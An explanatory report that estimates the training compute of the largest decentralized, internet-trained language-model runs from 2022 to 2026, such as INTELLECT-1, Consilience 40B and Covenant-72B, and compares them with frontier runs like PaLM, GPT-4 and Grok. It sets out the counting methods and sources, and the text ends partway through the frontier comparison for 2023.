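# Training compute of decentralized AI runs compared with frontier runs, 2022 to 2026

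## What is being compared, and how is training compute measured?

Decentralized training builds an AI model on computers in different places, often with different owners, that exchange their results over the public internet. The usual method instead puts thousands of specialised chips in one building, or a few neighbouring ones, and connects them with very fast cables. Several small companies, including Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research, have trained language models the decentralized way, using far less computation than OpenAI, Google or xAI use for theirs. The size of this gap matters to governments because many proposals for monitoring AI assume that the most powerful models come out of large, visible data centres. Those proposals therefore depend on decentralized training staying well behind, as the research group Epoch AI argued in *How far can decentralized training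 over the internet scale?* (2025). The gap in each year from 2022 to 2026 is measured by comparing the amount of arithmetic used to train the models.

### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and predicts what comes next. A training run sets the formula's billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Software first cuts the training text into tokens, pieces about as long as a short word or part of one. The computers then take a batch of tokens, compute the model's guess at each one, and measure the error. Next they compute the gradient, which shows which way a small change in each parameter would reduce that error, adjust the parameters accordingly, and move on to the next batch. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek v3, a large Chinese model, repeated this cycle roughly 235,000 times. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of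 training and uses broad data, while post-training covers the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow.

Nearly all the computation in training is multiplication and addition. One multiplication or addition of decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s measures a machine's speed in operations per second.

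Compute is a better measure than parameters or tokens alone, because a developer can train a huge model briefly or a small one for a long time. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute rises over more than seven orders of magnitude, as long as parameters and data grow together.

### Counting the operations

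When the parameter and token counts are public, a short rule gives the answer:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass finds the gradient by calculating how the error depends on each layer's parameters and on its inputs, and then passes the second result back to the layer before. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, so the backward pass adds 4.

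INTELLECT-1, a model that Prime Intellect trained over the internet in late 2024, has 10 billion parameters and learned from 1 trillion tokens:

6 × 10,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 6 × 10²² FLOP

The usual shorthand is 6e22, a 6 followed by 22 zeros. Epoch AI gives the same figure.

The rule is approximate. Kaplan and colleagues leave out the operations that compare each token with the earlier tokens in view, because these add little for wide models and short texts. The number of these operations depends on the length of the text as well as the model's size. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026), has 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text window of 2,048 tokens. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the comparisons take 2 × 80 × 2,048 × 8,192, or about 2.7 billion operations, which adds about 2% to a forward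 pass of 144 billion. Longer windows raise this share.

Researchers also differ over whether to count embedding parameters, which make up the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes how Kaplan and colleagues excluded them and the 2022 "Chinchilla" study included them. In Covenant-72B the table holds about 2.1 billion parameters, 3% of the model. Errors of a few percent are negligible when one run may be a thousand times the size of another.

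A much larger error is possible with mixture-of-experts models. Most of their parameters are split into blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so the rule should count only the parameters each token uses, called active parameters. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, started training such a model in August 2026. It has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). With a planned 18.75 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × 23 billion × 18.75 trillion, or 2.6e24 FLOP. The project's own total is about 2.7e24, as reported in Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Using all 535 billion parameters would give 6e25, more than twenty times too much.

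### Working from the hardware

Many companies publish neither parameter nor token counts. Details of their hardware are sometimes easier to come by, and these allow a second calculation:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × training time

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training operations. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the group's model database, gives a typical range of 30 to 50% for large runs. As an example, it estimates the training compute of ImageGPT, a 2020 image model whose developer reported about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. The V100's peak is 1.25e14 FLOP/s and a day has 86,400 seconds, so with an assumed utilization of 0.3 the total is 8.1e21 FLOP.

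INTELLECT-1 is a useful test because enough is public to try both methods. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the run lasted 42 days and used up to 112 Nvidia H100 chips at 36 to 41% utilization. An H100 peaks at about 9.9e14 FLOP/s in the number format common in training. At 37% utilization, 112 chips working for all 42 days would have done 1.5e23 FLOP, two and a half times the 6e22 from the first method. But the run began with only four machines of eight chips each and grew to fourteen machines. At the same utilization, the initial 32 chips would have done 4.3e22 FLOP over the whole period. The first method's figure falls between these two totals, as it should.

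Jaghouar and colleagues also report "compute utilization" of 83 to 96%, meaning the share of time when the machines were not busy communicating. Mistakenly using this figure in the formula would more than double the compute estimate.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when the details allow it, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilization. Decentralized projects tend to publish their parameter and token counts, so the simple rule for counting operations works for them, while many of the largest company models require the hardware method or a rougher estimate.

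### Three kinds of run

A decentralized training run uses machines at separate sites that exchange updates over the public internet. For example, INTELLECT-1 used machines on three continents, supplied by thirty contributors.

A multi-data-centre run also uses separate sites, but one company controls it and connects its own or rented data centres with dedicated links. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 were runs of this kind, though the distances between their sites are not public, as Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) note in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. Google split Gemini 2.5 across neighbouring buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* Microsoft has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres,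 according to Dylan Patel of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

A frontier run is one of the largest known training runs, by compute, for models released in a given year. It may take place at one site, as the run for xAI's Grok 3 did, or at several.

The literature does not use "decentralized" consistently. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) classifies Meta's Llama 3, trained on 16,000 H100s, as "organizational" decentralization and INTELLECT-1 as "community-driven". Kryś and colleagues reserve "decentralised" for training on community-provided computers without a central coordinator. This definition is reasonable for questions of control, but it is hard to apply because, as they acknowledge, no training protocol has become fully decentralized, and INTELLECT-1 accepted only approved participants.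 Whether a run used the public internet is easier to check, and the type of link also determines what the engineers can do.

### Why training needs fast links, and how to manage without them

In ordinary training, the chips must synchronize after every step. The simplest arrangement is data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups compute different gradients and must average them before the next step. A gradient has one number for each parameter, so at 32 bits per number, the gradient of a 10-billion-parameter model is 320 gigabits. The InfiniBand networks inside data centres carry up to 3.2 terabits per second and could send that in a tenth of a second. INTELLECT-1's sites had links of 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second, over which a single transfer would have taken between 80 seconds and 11 minutes. Each step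 needed only about 23 seconds of computing, so the chips would have been idle most of the time. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, this way over home connections would take 5,000 years at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

Low-communication training gets around this by having the sites exchange updates less often and send less data each time. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, reduces how often they communicate. Each site starts from the same copy of the model, trains alone for many steps, and calculates how far its parameters have moved. The sites then average these changes, use the average to update the shared copy, and start again from it. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a 150-million-parameter model on eight groups of machines that exchanged updates only every 500 steps, and the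 result was slightly better than ordinary training with the same compute. Later runs also compressed the updates. INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates every 100 steps and rounded each number from 32 bits to 8, which together cut the traffic 400-fold. Covenant-72B compressed its updates further. From every block of 4,096 numbers, each site sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, so 896 bits replaced 131,072, a 146-fold saving. Each site kept most of what it had left out and added it to its next update. Lidin and colleagues report that, on links of 500 megabits per second down and 110 up, the sites spent 70 seconds communicating for every 20 minutes of computing. With these methods, a model may learn less from each operation.

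### Where the estimates come from

Most public figures for frontier runs come from Epoch AI, whose database now covers more than 3,700 models. According to *Making sense of AI*, Epoch began in 2021 as volunteers collecting data on machine learning models and became an organisation after the success of a 2022 paper on compute trends. For its 2025 article on internet training, Epoch also reviewed over 100 papers on decentralized training and published an annotated database of them.

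When a developer reports its training compute, Epoch AI records that number. Otherwise, it estimates compute by counting operations or from the hardware used. It counts all operations equally, regardless of numerical precision, and records fine-tuning separately from the main total.

If the hardware is also unknown, compute has to be estimated from indirect evidence. For Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, Epoch AI used the known cost of training and a cloud provider's rental price. For models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, it used benchmark scores. It fitted a curve relating score to compute for each benchmark, using models whose compute is known, then found the compute that matched the unknown model's score and took the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute by withholding the true figures, and the estimates were off by a factor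 of 2.2 on average. One of the largest errors was for DeepSeek-V2, which the method put at 4.6e24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0e24.

Test scores don't help estimate the training compute of reasoning models, because these models use extra compute while answering and so score higher than their training alone would suggest. Estimates for these models are educated guesses, such as Epoch AI's figure of 1.5e26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, which is based largely on the likely size of Anthropic's smaller models and on what rival companies were training at the time.

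Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to its database entries, and each label stands for a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. The uncertainty is mostly in the frontier estimates. If a frontier estimate labeled "likely" is 1,000 times the compute of a well-documented decentralized run, the true multiple could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000. A twofold change in the multiple from one year to the next may therefore be only estimation error.

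### Ratios and yearly multiples

The compute gap is the training compute of the year's largest frontier run divided by that of the year's largest decentralized run. A ratio is more useful than a difference here because the difference depends almost entirely on the frontier run. If the frontier run used 5e26 FLOP and the decentralized run used 6e22, making the decentralized run ten times larger would cut the ratio by a factor of ten but barely change the difference.

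Growth is also best expressed as a multiple, because training compute multiplies over time. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* found that it had grown 10-billion-fold since 2010 and had recently been doubling about every six months, or quadrupling each year. Epoch AI later analyzed the largest models and estimated growth at 4.2 times a year, which it attributed to more chips (1.7 times a year), longer runs (1.5) and faster chips (1.4). Yearly multiples also let us compare runs released at uneven intervals. For example, a 36-fold increase over two years is 6 times a year, since 6 × 6 = 36.

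The two measures are related, since next year's gap equals this year's gap times the frontier's yearly growth multiple, divided by the decentralized one. For example, a frontier run of 1,000 units and a decentralized run of 1 unit have a 1,000-fold gap. If the frontier run grows fourfold over the next year and the decentralized run grows eightfold, the gap halves to 500-fold, even though the difference in units grows from 999 to 3,992.

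## What were the largest decentralized runs of each year, and how much compute did they use?

The largest documented decentralized run used about 1.3e20 FLOP in 2022 and about 4.8e23 FLOP in 2026, a roughly 3,700-fold increase. The trend between those years is less certain because there is no reliable figure for 2023 and the two available figures for 2025 differ by a factor of two.

Each run is listed under the year its developer released the finished model, or stopped training if there was no finished model. Only computation done over the internet counts, so if a project starts from a model that someone else trained in a data centre, that earlier training is excluded. Runs are ranked by total operations, so a very large model trained for two days can rank below a small one trained for a month. Figures without a named source are calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens.

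### 2022: GPT-JT

In November 2022 the company Together released GPT-JT, a language model with 6 billion parameters. Together did not train it from scratch. It took GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI had trained conventionally in 2021, and fine-tuned it on machines joined by slow links. By Together's count the fine-tuning used about 3.5 billion tokens, so the decentralized part comes to:

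6 × 6,000,000,000 × 3,500,000,000 = 1.3e20 FLOP

GPT-J was trained on about 400 billion tokens, which by the same rule took 1.4e22 FLOP. Less than 1% of the compute behind GPT-JT was therefore decentralized, and counting all of it would overstate the 2022 figure more than a hundredfold.

GPT-JT may also be a low starting point. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) reports that an earlier volunteer project took 22 days on consumer hardware to do a job that would have taken a standard machine with eight V100 chips more than three months. At 30% utilization, such a machine does about 2e21 FLOP in three months, which would put the project well above GPT-JT. Small models often get much lower utilization, so the true figure could be several times lower. Even so, growth rates that start from GPT-JT are somewhat suspect.

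### 2023: two experiments

The candidates for the largest decentralized run of 2023 are experiments from research papers. Epoch AI describes two of them, SWARM and CocktailSGD, in its review of training over the internet, but gives no compute estimate for either.

SWARM, by Ryabinin and colleagues, splits the model itself among the machines, so that each holds a few layers. The first machine runs a batch of text through its layers and sends the results to the next, and so on to the last. The gradient then travels back along the chain. This arrangement, called pipeline parallelism, lets machines with little memory help train a model that none of them could hold alone. Communication also takes up a smaller share of the time as models grow, because doubling the width of a layer roughly quadruples the arithmetic for each token but only doubles the data sent to the next machine.

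The SWARM researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters that uses the same parameters in many of its layers. Without this sharing it would have about 13 billion, and its training compute depends on that larger number. At 13 billion parameters, the experiment would have matched GPT-JT's compute after 1.6 billion tokens, and a run of 100 billion tokens would have used 7.8e21 FLOP.

CocktailSGD is a gradient compression method that its developers tested by fine-tuning existing models of up to 20 billion parameters. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on about 1 billion tokens would match GPT-JT's compute. Reaching 1e21 FLOP would take more than 8 billion tokens, over twice as many as Together used for GPT-JT, which would be a lot of text for a test of a compression method.

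The 2023 figure is probably between 1e20 and 1e22, and SWARM is the more likely of the two runs to be near the top of that range. The figure is almost certainly below 6e22, because Epoch AI's list of the largest decentralized pretraining runs starts at that level and includes none from 2023. The range is too wide to measure year-to-year growth, so it is better to leave 2023 blank in the series than to guess.

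### 2024: INTELLECT-1

In July 2024, Prime Intellect published OpenDiLoCo, its reproduction of DiLoCo, on models of up to 1.1 billion parameters. The largest test used four machines that exchanged updates every 125 steps. It needed 20% more compute than a comparable run in a single cluster to reach the same prediction error, according to *Intellect 1 release*, a commentary on Prime Intellect's next model. That is one of the few direct measurements of how much extra compute infrequent communication requires. The test was far too small to be the year's largest decentralized run. With 1.1 billion parameters, it would have needed 9 trillion tokens to match the compute used for Prime Intellect's next model.

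Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, finished late in the year, was the largest decentralized run of 2024 and used 6e22 FLOP. It is the best-documented run in the series.

It is less clear how much training over the internet hurt INTELLECT-1's performance, but two indirect comparisons do not suggest a large loss. Prime Intellect did not train a matching model conventionally, as *Intellect 1 release* points out, but INTELLECT-1's benchmark results look similar to those of other models of the same size trained on the same amount of text. Epoch AI also estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score around 98 on Epoch's capability index, close to the score of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model of the same period that used a similar amount of compute.

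In the other large run of 2024, Nous Research trained a 15-billion-parameter model. Anyone could follow the model's test scores on a website while it trained, according to VentureBeat's *Nous Research is training an AI model using machines*. The machines came from five suppliers, including Oracle and Lambda Labs, and joined partway through as they became available. The project's code page, Nous Research's *DisTrO*, lists the run under 2 December 2024.

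With half as many parameters again as INTELLECT-1, this run might seem the larger of the two. Nous Research did not give a token count, but Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* puts the length of the run at a little over 11,000 steps, and that is enough to settle the ranking. To equal 6e22 FLOP, a 15-billion-parameter model needs about 670 billion tokens:

6e22 ÷ (6 × 15,000,000,000) = 6.7e11 tokens

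That total works out to 61 million tokens per step over 11,000 steps. DeepSeek v3, a model more than forty times the size, used batches of about 63 million tokens. A batch of 4 to 8 million tokens would be more typical for a 15-billion-parameter model and would put the run's compute between 4e21 and 8e21 FLOP, roughly a tenth of INTELLECT-1's.

### 2025: Consilience 40B

Nous Research then built Psyche, a network that lets computers in different places join a training run and uses the Solana blockchain to coordinate them. Its first big project was Consilience 40B, a model with 40 billion parameters. Nous Research screened the participants for this trial phase. Machines on Psyche exchanged updates after every step, whereas INTELLECT-1's machines trained alone for 100 steps at a time. An optimizer called DeMo made this practical by sending the larger changes first and holding back the small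 ones until they had added up to something significant.

Lidin and colleagues, who compared Consilience with their own Covenant-72B, list it at 1.2 trillion tokens:

6 × 40,000,000,000 × 1,200,000,000,000 = 2.9e23 FLOP

Epoch AI implies a higher compute figure for Consilience 40B. In December 2025 it named INTELLECT-1, Consilience 40B and an 8-billion-parameter model from Pluralis Research as the largest decentralized pretraining runs so far, and said that they used between 6e22 and 6e23 FLOP. It did not say which run used the most, but it was probably Consilience. INTELLECT-1 is at the bottom of the range, and the Pluralis model would have needed 12.5 trillion tokens to reach the top, more than ten times as many as any decentralized run on record. For a 40-billion-parameter model, 6e23 FLOP means 2.5 trillion tokens, about double the count that Lidin and colleagues give for Consilience.

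The lower figure looks better supported. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes Consilience as the largest distributed pretraining run ever by both parameters and dataset size. If that is right, it used more than INTELLECT-1's 1 trillion tokens and so more than 2.4e23 FLOP, which is consistent with 1.2 trillion tokens. Lidin and colleagues also tie their count to a specific saved copy of the model, which they downloaded and tested. Although they have an interest in the ranking, they place Covenant-72B, at 4.8e23 FLOP, above every earlier decentralized run in compute, which would be wrong if Consilience had used 6e23.

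The two figures could both be right if Epoch AI rounded up or counted the compute used for two models. The Psyche Foundation hosts two separate 40-billion-parameter Consilience models, one last updated on 1 August and the other on 14 August, and Lidin and colleagues tested only the second. The best single estimate for 2025 is 2.9e23, with 6e23 as an upper limit.

Nous Research seems to have stopped the Consilience run rather than finished it. Lidin and colleagues still called it "ongoing" in March 2026, but Nous Research describes it in the past tense as a demonstration that had served its purpose, and says that Psyche would move on to training several new models in parallel. The first of these were small experiments to choose the best mix of training text. This is consistent with the Psyche Foundation's collection, where several 4-billion-parameter models named after different text mixtures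 appeared after the last Consilience update in August. Nous Research does not claim that Consilience reached a planned number of tokens.

Consilience was also a weak model for its compute. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, Lidin and colleagues measured its score at 24.2%, about what guessing would earn. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% with a fifth of the compute. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, Consilience scored 31.1% and INTELLECT-1 scored 44.8%. This may be partly because Consilience never went through the last phase of a normal training run, in which developers make smaller adjustments to the model and switch to better text. The series measures how much computation each run used, so a run's position in it is a poor guide to how good the model was.

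On the available evidence, no other decentralized run of 2025 used nearly as much compute as Consilience. Pluralis trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with volunteers, building on SWARM, but a model of that size would need 6.4 trillion training tokens to match Consilience. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 was a post-training run. Its successor, INTELLECT-3, was larger, but Epoch AI notes that Prime Intellect trained it in a centralized setting, so it doesn't count as a decentralized run.

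Nous Research also used Psyche to post-train Hermes 4.3, starting from a 36-billion-parameter model by the Chinese company ByteDance. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* gives an average speed of 144,000 tokens per second across 24 nodes but no total. At that speed, the network performed about 3.1e16 useful FLOP per second and would have needed 107 days of continuous training to match the compute used for Consilience. Post-training of this kind usually takes a small fraction of that. Nous Research trained the model twice, first conventionally and then on Psyche, and the Psyche version scored higher on a set of downstream tests.

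### 2026: Covenant-72B

The largest decentralized run on record is Covenant-72B. A team called Templar, later Covenant AI, started it on 12 September 2025 and planned to use at least 1.2 trillion tokens, according to Templar's *Checkpoint One*. In their report of March 2026, Lidin and colleagues put the final count at about 1.1 trillion:

6 × 72,000,000,000 × 1,100,000,000,000 = 4.8e23 FLOP

TAO Daily's *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B*, published on a cryptocurrency news site, gives roughly 1.2 trillion tokens, which would imply 5.2e23 FLOP. The developers' own report is the better source, and it has enough detail to check its figure of 1.1 trillion. Each participant processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, or about 393,000 tokens. An average of 16.9 participants contributed at a time, for a total of 6.6 million tokens per step, so 1.1 trillion tokens took about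 165,000 steps. Lidin and colleagues place step 80,000 "towards the middle of training", which is consistent with that estimate.

Each round of 30 steps in the Covenant-72B run took a little over 21 minutes, including the exchange of updates. At that pace, 165,000 steps take 81 days, so without interruptions the run would have ended at the start of December 2025. Epoch AI still described it as under way on 29 December. The run counts towards 2026 because the developers presented the finished model that year, though most of the computation probably took place in 2025.

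Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join Covenant-72B, whereas Prime Intellect and Nous Research approved participants in INTELLECT-1 and Consilience beforehand. The hardware requirement ruled out most hobbyists. Participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for contributing to AI projects. Paying strangers for updates gave them a reason to send junk or copy one another, so the organisers needed a way to catch them.

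A program called Gauntlet checked participants' work. In each round, it took a sample of participants and measured the model's error on a small amount of text before and after applying each participant's update. An update that reduced the error earned a good score. Gauntlet also compared the improvement on the text it had assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. Training on the assigned text should improve the model most on that text, so a bigger improvement on other text suggested copying and led to a negative score. The best updates, at most 20 per round, went into the shared model.

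The figure of 4.8e23 FLOP counts only the training behind updates that Gauntlet accepted. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates and Gauntlet accepted 16.9, so about three in ten updates went unused. If the rejected participants had all done a full share of honest training, the network would have performed about 6.9e23 FLOP, but some were presumably rejected because they had not. Compute counts for conventional runs also usually leave out wasted work, such as training lost when chips fail and engineers restart from an earlier copy of the model.

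At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. The exact number is unknown because Lidin and colleagues counted accounts on the blockchain, and an account can change hands. Decentralized developers don't fully control their compute budgets, and participation in this run was lower than the organisers had expected. To reach their token target, they lengthened the training schedule partway through, holding the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps before letting it fall again.

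The finished model scored close to conventionally trained ones. Lidin and colleagues compared it with K2, a 65-billion-parameter model that the LLM360 project trained in an ordinary cluster on 1.4 trillion tokens, and with Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, trained on 2 trillion. By the counting rule, those two used 5.5e23 and 8.4e23 FLOP. On MMLU, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, K2 65.5% and LLaMA-2-70B 65.6%. On HellaSwag, which tests common-sense completion of short descriptions, Covenant-72B scored lowest, at 80.6%, against 82.9% for K2 and 84.3% for LLaMA-2-70B.

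Better training data explains some of this. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, while the Covenant team had newer web data and mixed instructions and mathematics into the last 14 billion tokens. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the data from the effect of training over the internet, but it makes it hard to argue that an operation in a decentralized run contributes only a small fraction as much as one in a data centre, at least with 20 participants or fewer.

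### 2026: Pluralis-8B

Pluralis Research took the opposite approach to hardware. In Pluralis-8B, a run open to anyone, 330 contributor machines took part over 40 days, most of them with consumer graphics cards on internet connections, alongside a few machines that Pluralis ran itself. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, give the model's size as 8.6 billion parameters and the training text as 500 billion tokens:

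6 × 8,600,000,000 × 500,000,000,000 = 2.6e22 FLOP

At the reported speed of about 170,000 tokens per second, training would take 34 days, which is consistent with a 40-day run that had some slow stretches.

Pluralis used pipeline parallelism because the graphics cards in its run could not each hold a full copy of its model, whereas each of Covenant-72B's participants held a full copy of theirs. It divided the model into seven stages and gave each machine one stage, with many machines holding the same one. Separate coordinating programs sent each batch through one machine per stage, favouring faster machines and skipping any that had dropped out. The routing had to be flexible because machines joined the run 669 times and left it 607 times. Pluralis also compressed the signals passed between stages about a hundredfold. Machines holding the same stage kept their copies consistent by averaging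 a small part of their parameters while training continued.

Pluralis-8B used less than half as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had in 2024 and about one-eighteenth as much as Covenant-72B. It is important because it is the first documented case of a multi-billion-parameter model pretrained from start to finish mainly on consumer equipment. The other large runs mostly used data-centre chips in different data centres. Avraham and colleagues report that the training error stayed close to that of a centralized reference run.

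### Was there a larger run by the end of 2026?

Several later projects advertised more parameters than Covenant-72B, but a run's compute also depends on how many tokens it trains on. According to Cruz's *Orion-100B*, Macrocosmos, another developer on Bittensor, stopped training its 100-billion-parameter Orion-100B after two days and 1.1 billion tokens. That run used only 6.6e20 FLOP. Judging by 0G's *DiLoCoX 107B decentralized AI training*, DiLoCoX-107B is a training framework and not a completed model in the usual sense.

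Victor's *Bittensor This Week* reports a demonstration with a 176-billion-parameter model on four machines linked by the internet. It gives no token count, but four machines are too few to come close to the compute record. Covenant-72B took about 17 participants 81 days, and four participants with the same computing power each would have needed most of a year to do the same training.

Teutonic-I, an 8.6-billion-parameter model that came out of an open competition between June and August 2026, is the hardest case to rule out as a larger run than Covenant-72B. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I* explains that each contestant chose its own data, hardware and length of training, and there is no total for tokens or compute. Together the contestants would have had to train on about 9 trillion tokens to match Covenant-72B's compute.

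Some indirect evidence suggests that Covenant-72B remained the largest completed run. When Cruz surveyed the field in mid-2026, he named INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B as the earlier efforts. Dendrite Holdings compared Teutonic-I with the same three models in August. There are no known reports of a larger completed run from Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Covenant AI or Pluralis since then, but such projects often announce their results only on their own websites, so a run that finished in the autumn could have attracted little notice.

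Covenant AI also left Bittensor, the network it had trained on, after completing the model. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* reports that the company left because its founder accused one of Bittensor's co-founders of trying to take back control of the project. The Teutonic competition later ran on the same part of Bittensor that had hosted Covenant-72B. A successor to Covenant-72B would therefore have had to recruit participants elsewhere.

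### The series from 2022 to 2026

The training compute of the largest decentralized run grew about 480-fold in the two years from GPT-JT to INTELLECT-1, or 22-fold a year. Growth then slowed to about fivefold a year, with an eightfold increase over the roughly fifteen months from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B.

Much of the first rate reflects a one-time change from fine-tuning to pretraining. Together adapted an existing model, while Prime Intellect trained one from scratch, which takes far more text. The second rate is the better guide to recent progress because it compares two pretraining runs with well-documented token counts, though two data points are weak evidence of a trend.

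Epoch AI has published a growth rate of about 20-fold a year, based on a 600,000-fold increase since 2020. If it used the top of its range, 6e23 FLOP, as the end point, substituting 2.9e23 lowers the rate only to about 17-fold, because the factor-of-two difference is spread over several years. Epoch AI's rate is higher than the recent fivefold rate mainly because it starts in 2020, when decentralized training consisted of very small experiments and a few organised projects with rented data-centre chips could increase the scale many times over.

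For 2024 and 2026, the table below lists the year's largest run first. Participant counts are not comparable across rows, since some developers counted companies and others counted machines or blockchain accounts.

| Year | Run | Organiser and date | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | Calculated FLOP | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-JT (fine-tune of GPT-J) | Together, November 2022 | 6 billion | 3.5 billion | unknown | 1.3e20 | none found |
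| 2023 | SWARM experiment | Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023 | 1 billion (about 13 billion without sharing) | unknown | unknown | probably 1e20 to 1e22 | none found |
| 2023 | CocktailSGD fine-tunes | research team, 2023 | up to 20 billion | unknown | unknown | probably under 1e21 | none found |
| 2024 | INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect, late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 30 providers, at most 14 machines at once | 6.0e22 | 6e22 (Epoch AI) |
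| 2024 | Nous 15B | Nous Research, December 2024 | 15 billion | unknown | 5 providers | probably under 1e22 | none found |
| 2024 | OpenDiLoCo | Prime Intellect, July 2024 | 1.1 billion | unknown | 4 machines | well below INTELLECT-1 | none found |
| 2025 | Consilience 40B (stopped) | Nous Research, about August 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | unknown, by approval only | 2.9e23 | at most 6e23 (Epoch AI) |
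| 2026 | Covenant-72B | Covenant AI, March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | at least 70 accounts, at most 20 at once | 4.8e23 | none found |
| 2026 | Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 machines | 2.6e22 | none found |

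## How much compute did frontier runs of the same years use?

The largest known frontier run used about 2.5e24 FLOP in 2022 and about 5e26 in 2025, a 200-fold increase. The largest run of 2026 probably used around 1e27. That estimate is based on a reported chip count and several assumptions, because none of the leading developers seems to have published its own figure.

As with the decentralized runs, each model counts towards the year it was released. Epoch AI's list of large models labels its estimates high-precision, low-precision or speculative. Low-precision estimates can still be useful. The one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 3.4e25 FLOP, with a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26, or about threefold in either direction. The table lists each year's largest run first, and "calculated" marks figures whose arithmetic is explained below.

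| Year | Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Source | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | PaLM | Google | 2.5e24 | calculated from parameters and tokens | high |
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 5.0e25 | Epoch AI | low |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1e25 | Epoch AI | low |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8e25 | Epoch AI | high |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 3.8e25 | Epoch AI | low |
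| 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | about 5e26 | Epoch AI | uncertain, perhaps twofold |
| 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI | 4.6e26 | Epoch AI | labeled high |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | about 2.6e26 | calculated from hardware | 9e25 to 7e26 |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5e26 | Epoch AI | speculative |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | less than GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI | no exact figure |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | about 1e27 | calculated from hardware | 4e26 to 3e27 |
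| 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 | Anthropic, Google | none found | none found | unknown |

### 2022 to 2024

The 2022 figure is the easiest to check. Google published both counts for PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens:

6 × 540,000,000,000 × 780,000,000,000 = 2.5e24 FLOP

OpenAI did not publish the parameter or token count for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, so Epoch AI estimated the training compute at 2.1e25 FLOP from the hardware and the length of the run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that, according to leaked data examined by SemiAnalysis, the run used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At their peak speed of about 3.1e14 FLOP/s each, 25,000 A100s would do 6.4e25 FLOP in 95 days. Epoch AI's estimate implies a utilization of about 33%, which is normal for a run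 of that size.

Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra probably used more compute than GPT-4. Epoch AI's figure of 5.0e25 combines an estimate from benchmark scores with others based on the hardware details Google disclosed. Google announced the model in December 2023 but didn't release it to the public until February 2024. Counting it towards 2024 would lower the 2023 figure to GPT-4's 2.1e25 and raise the 2024 figure to 5.0e25.

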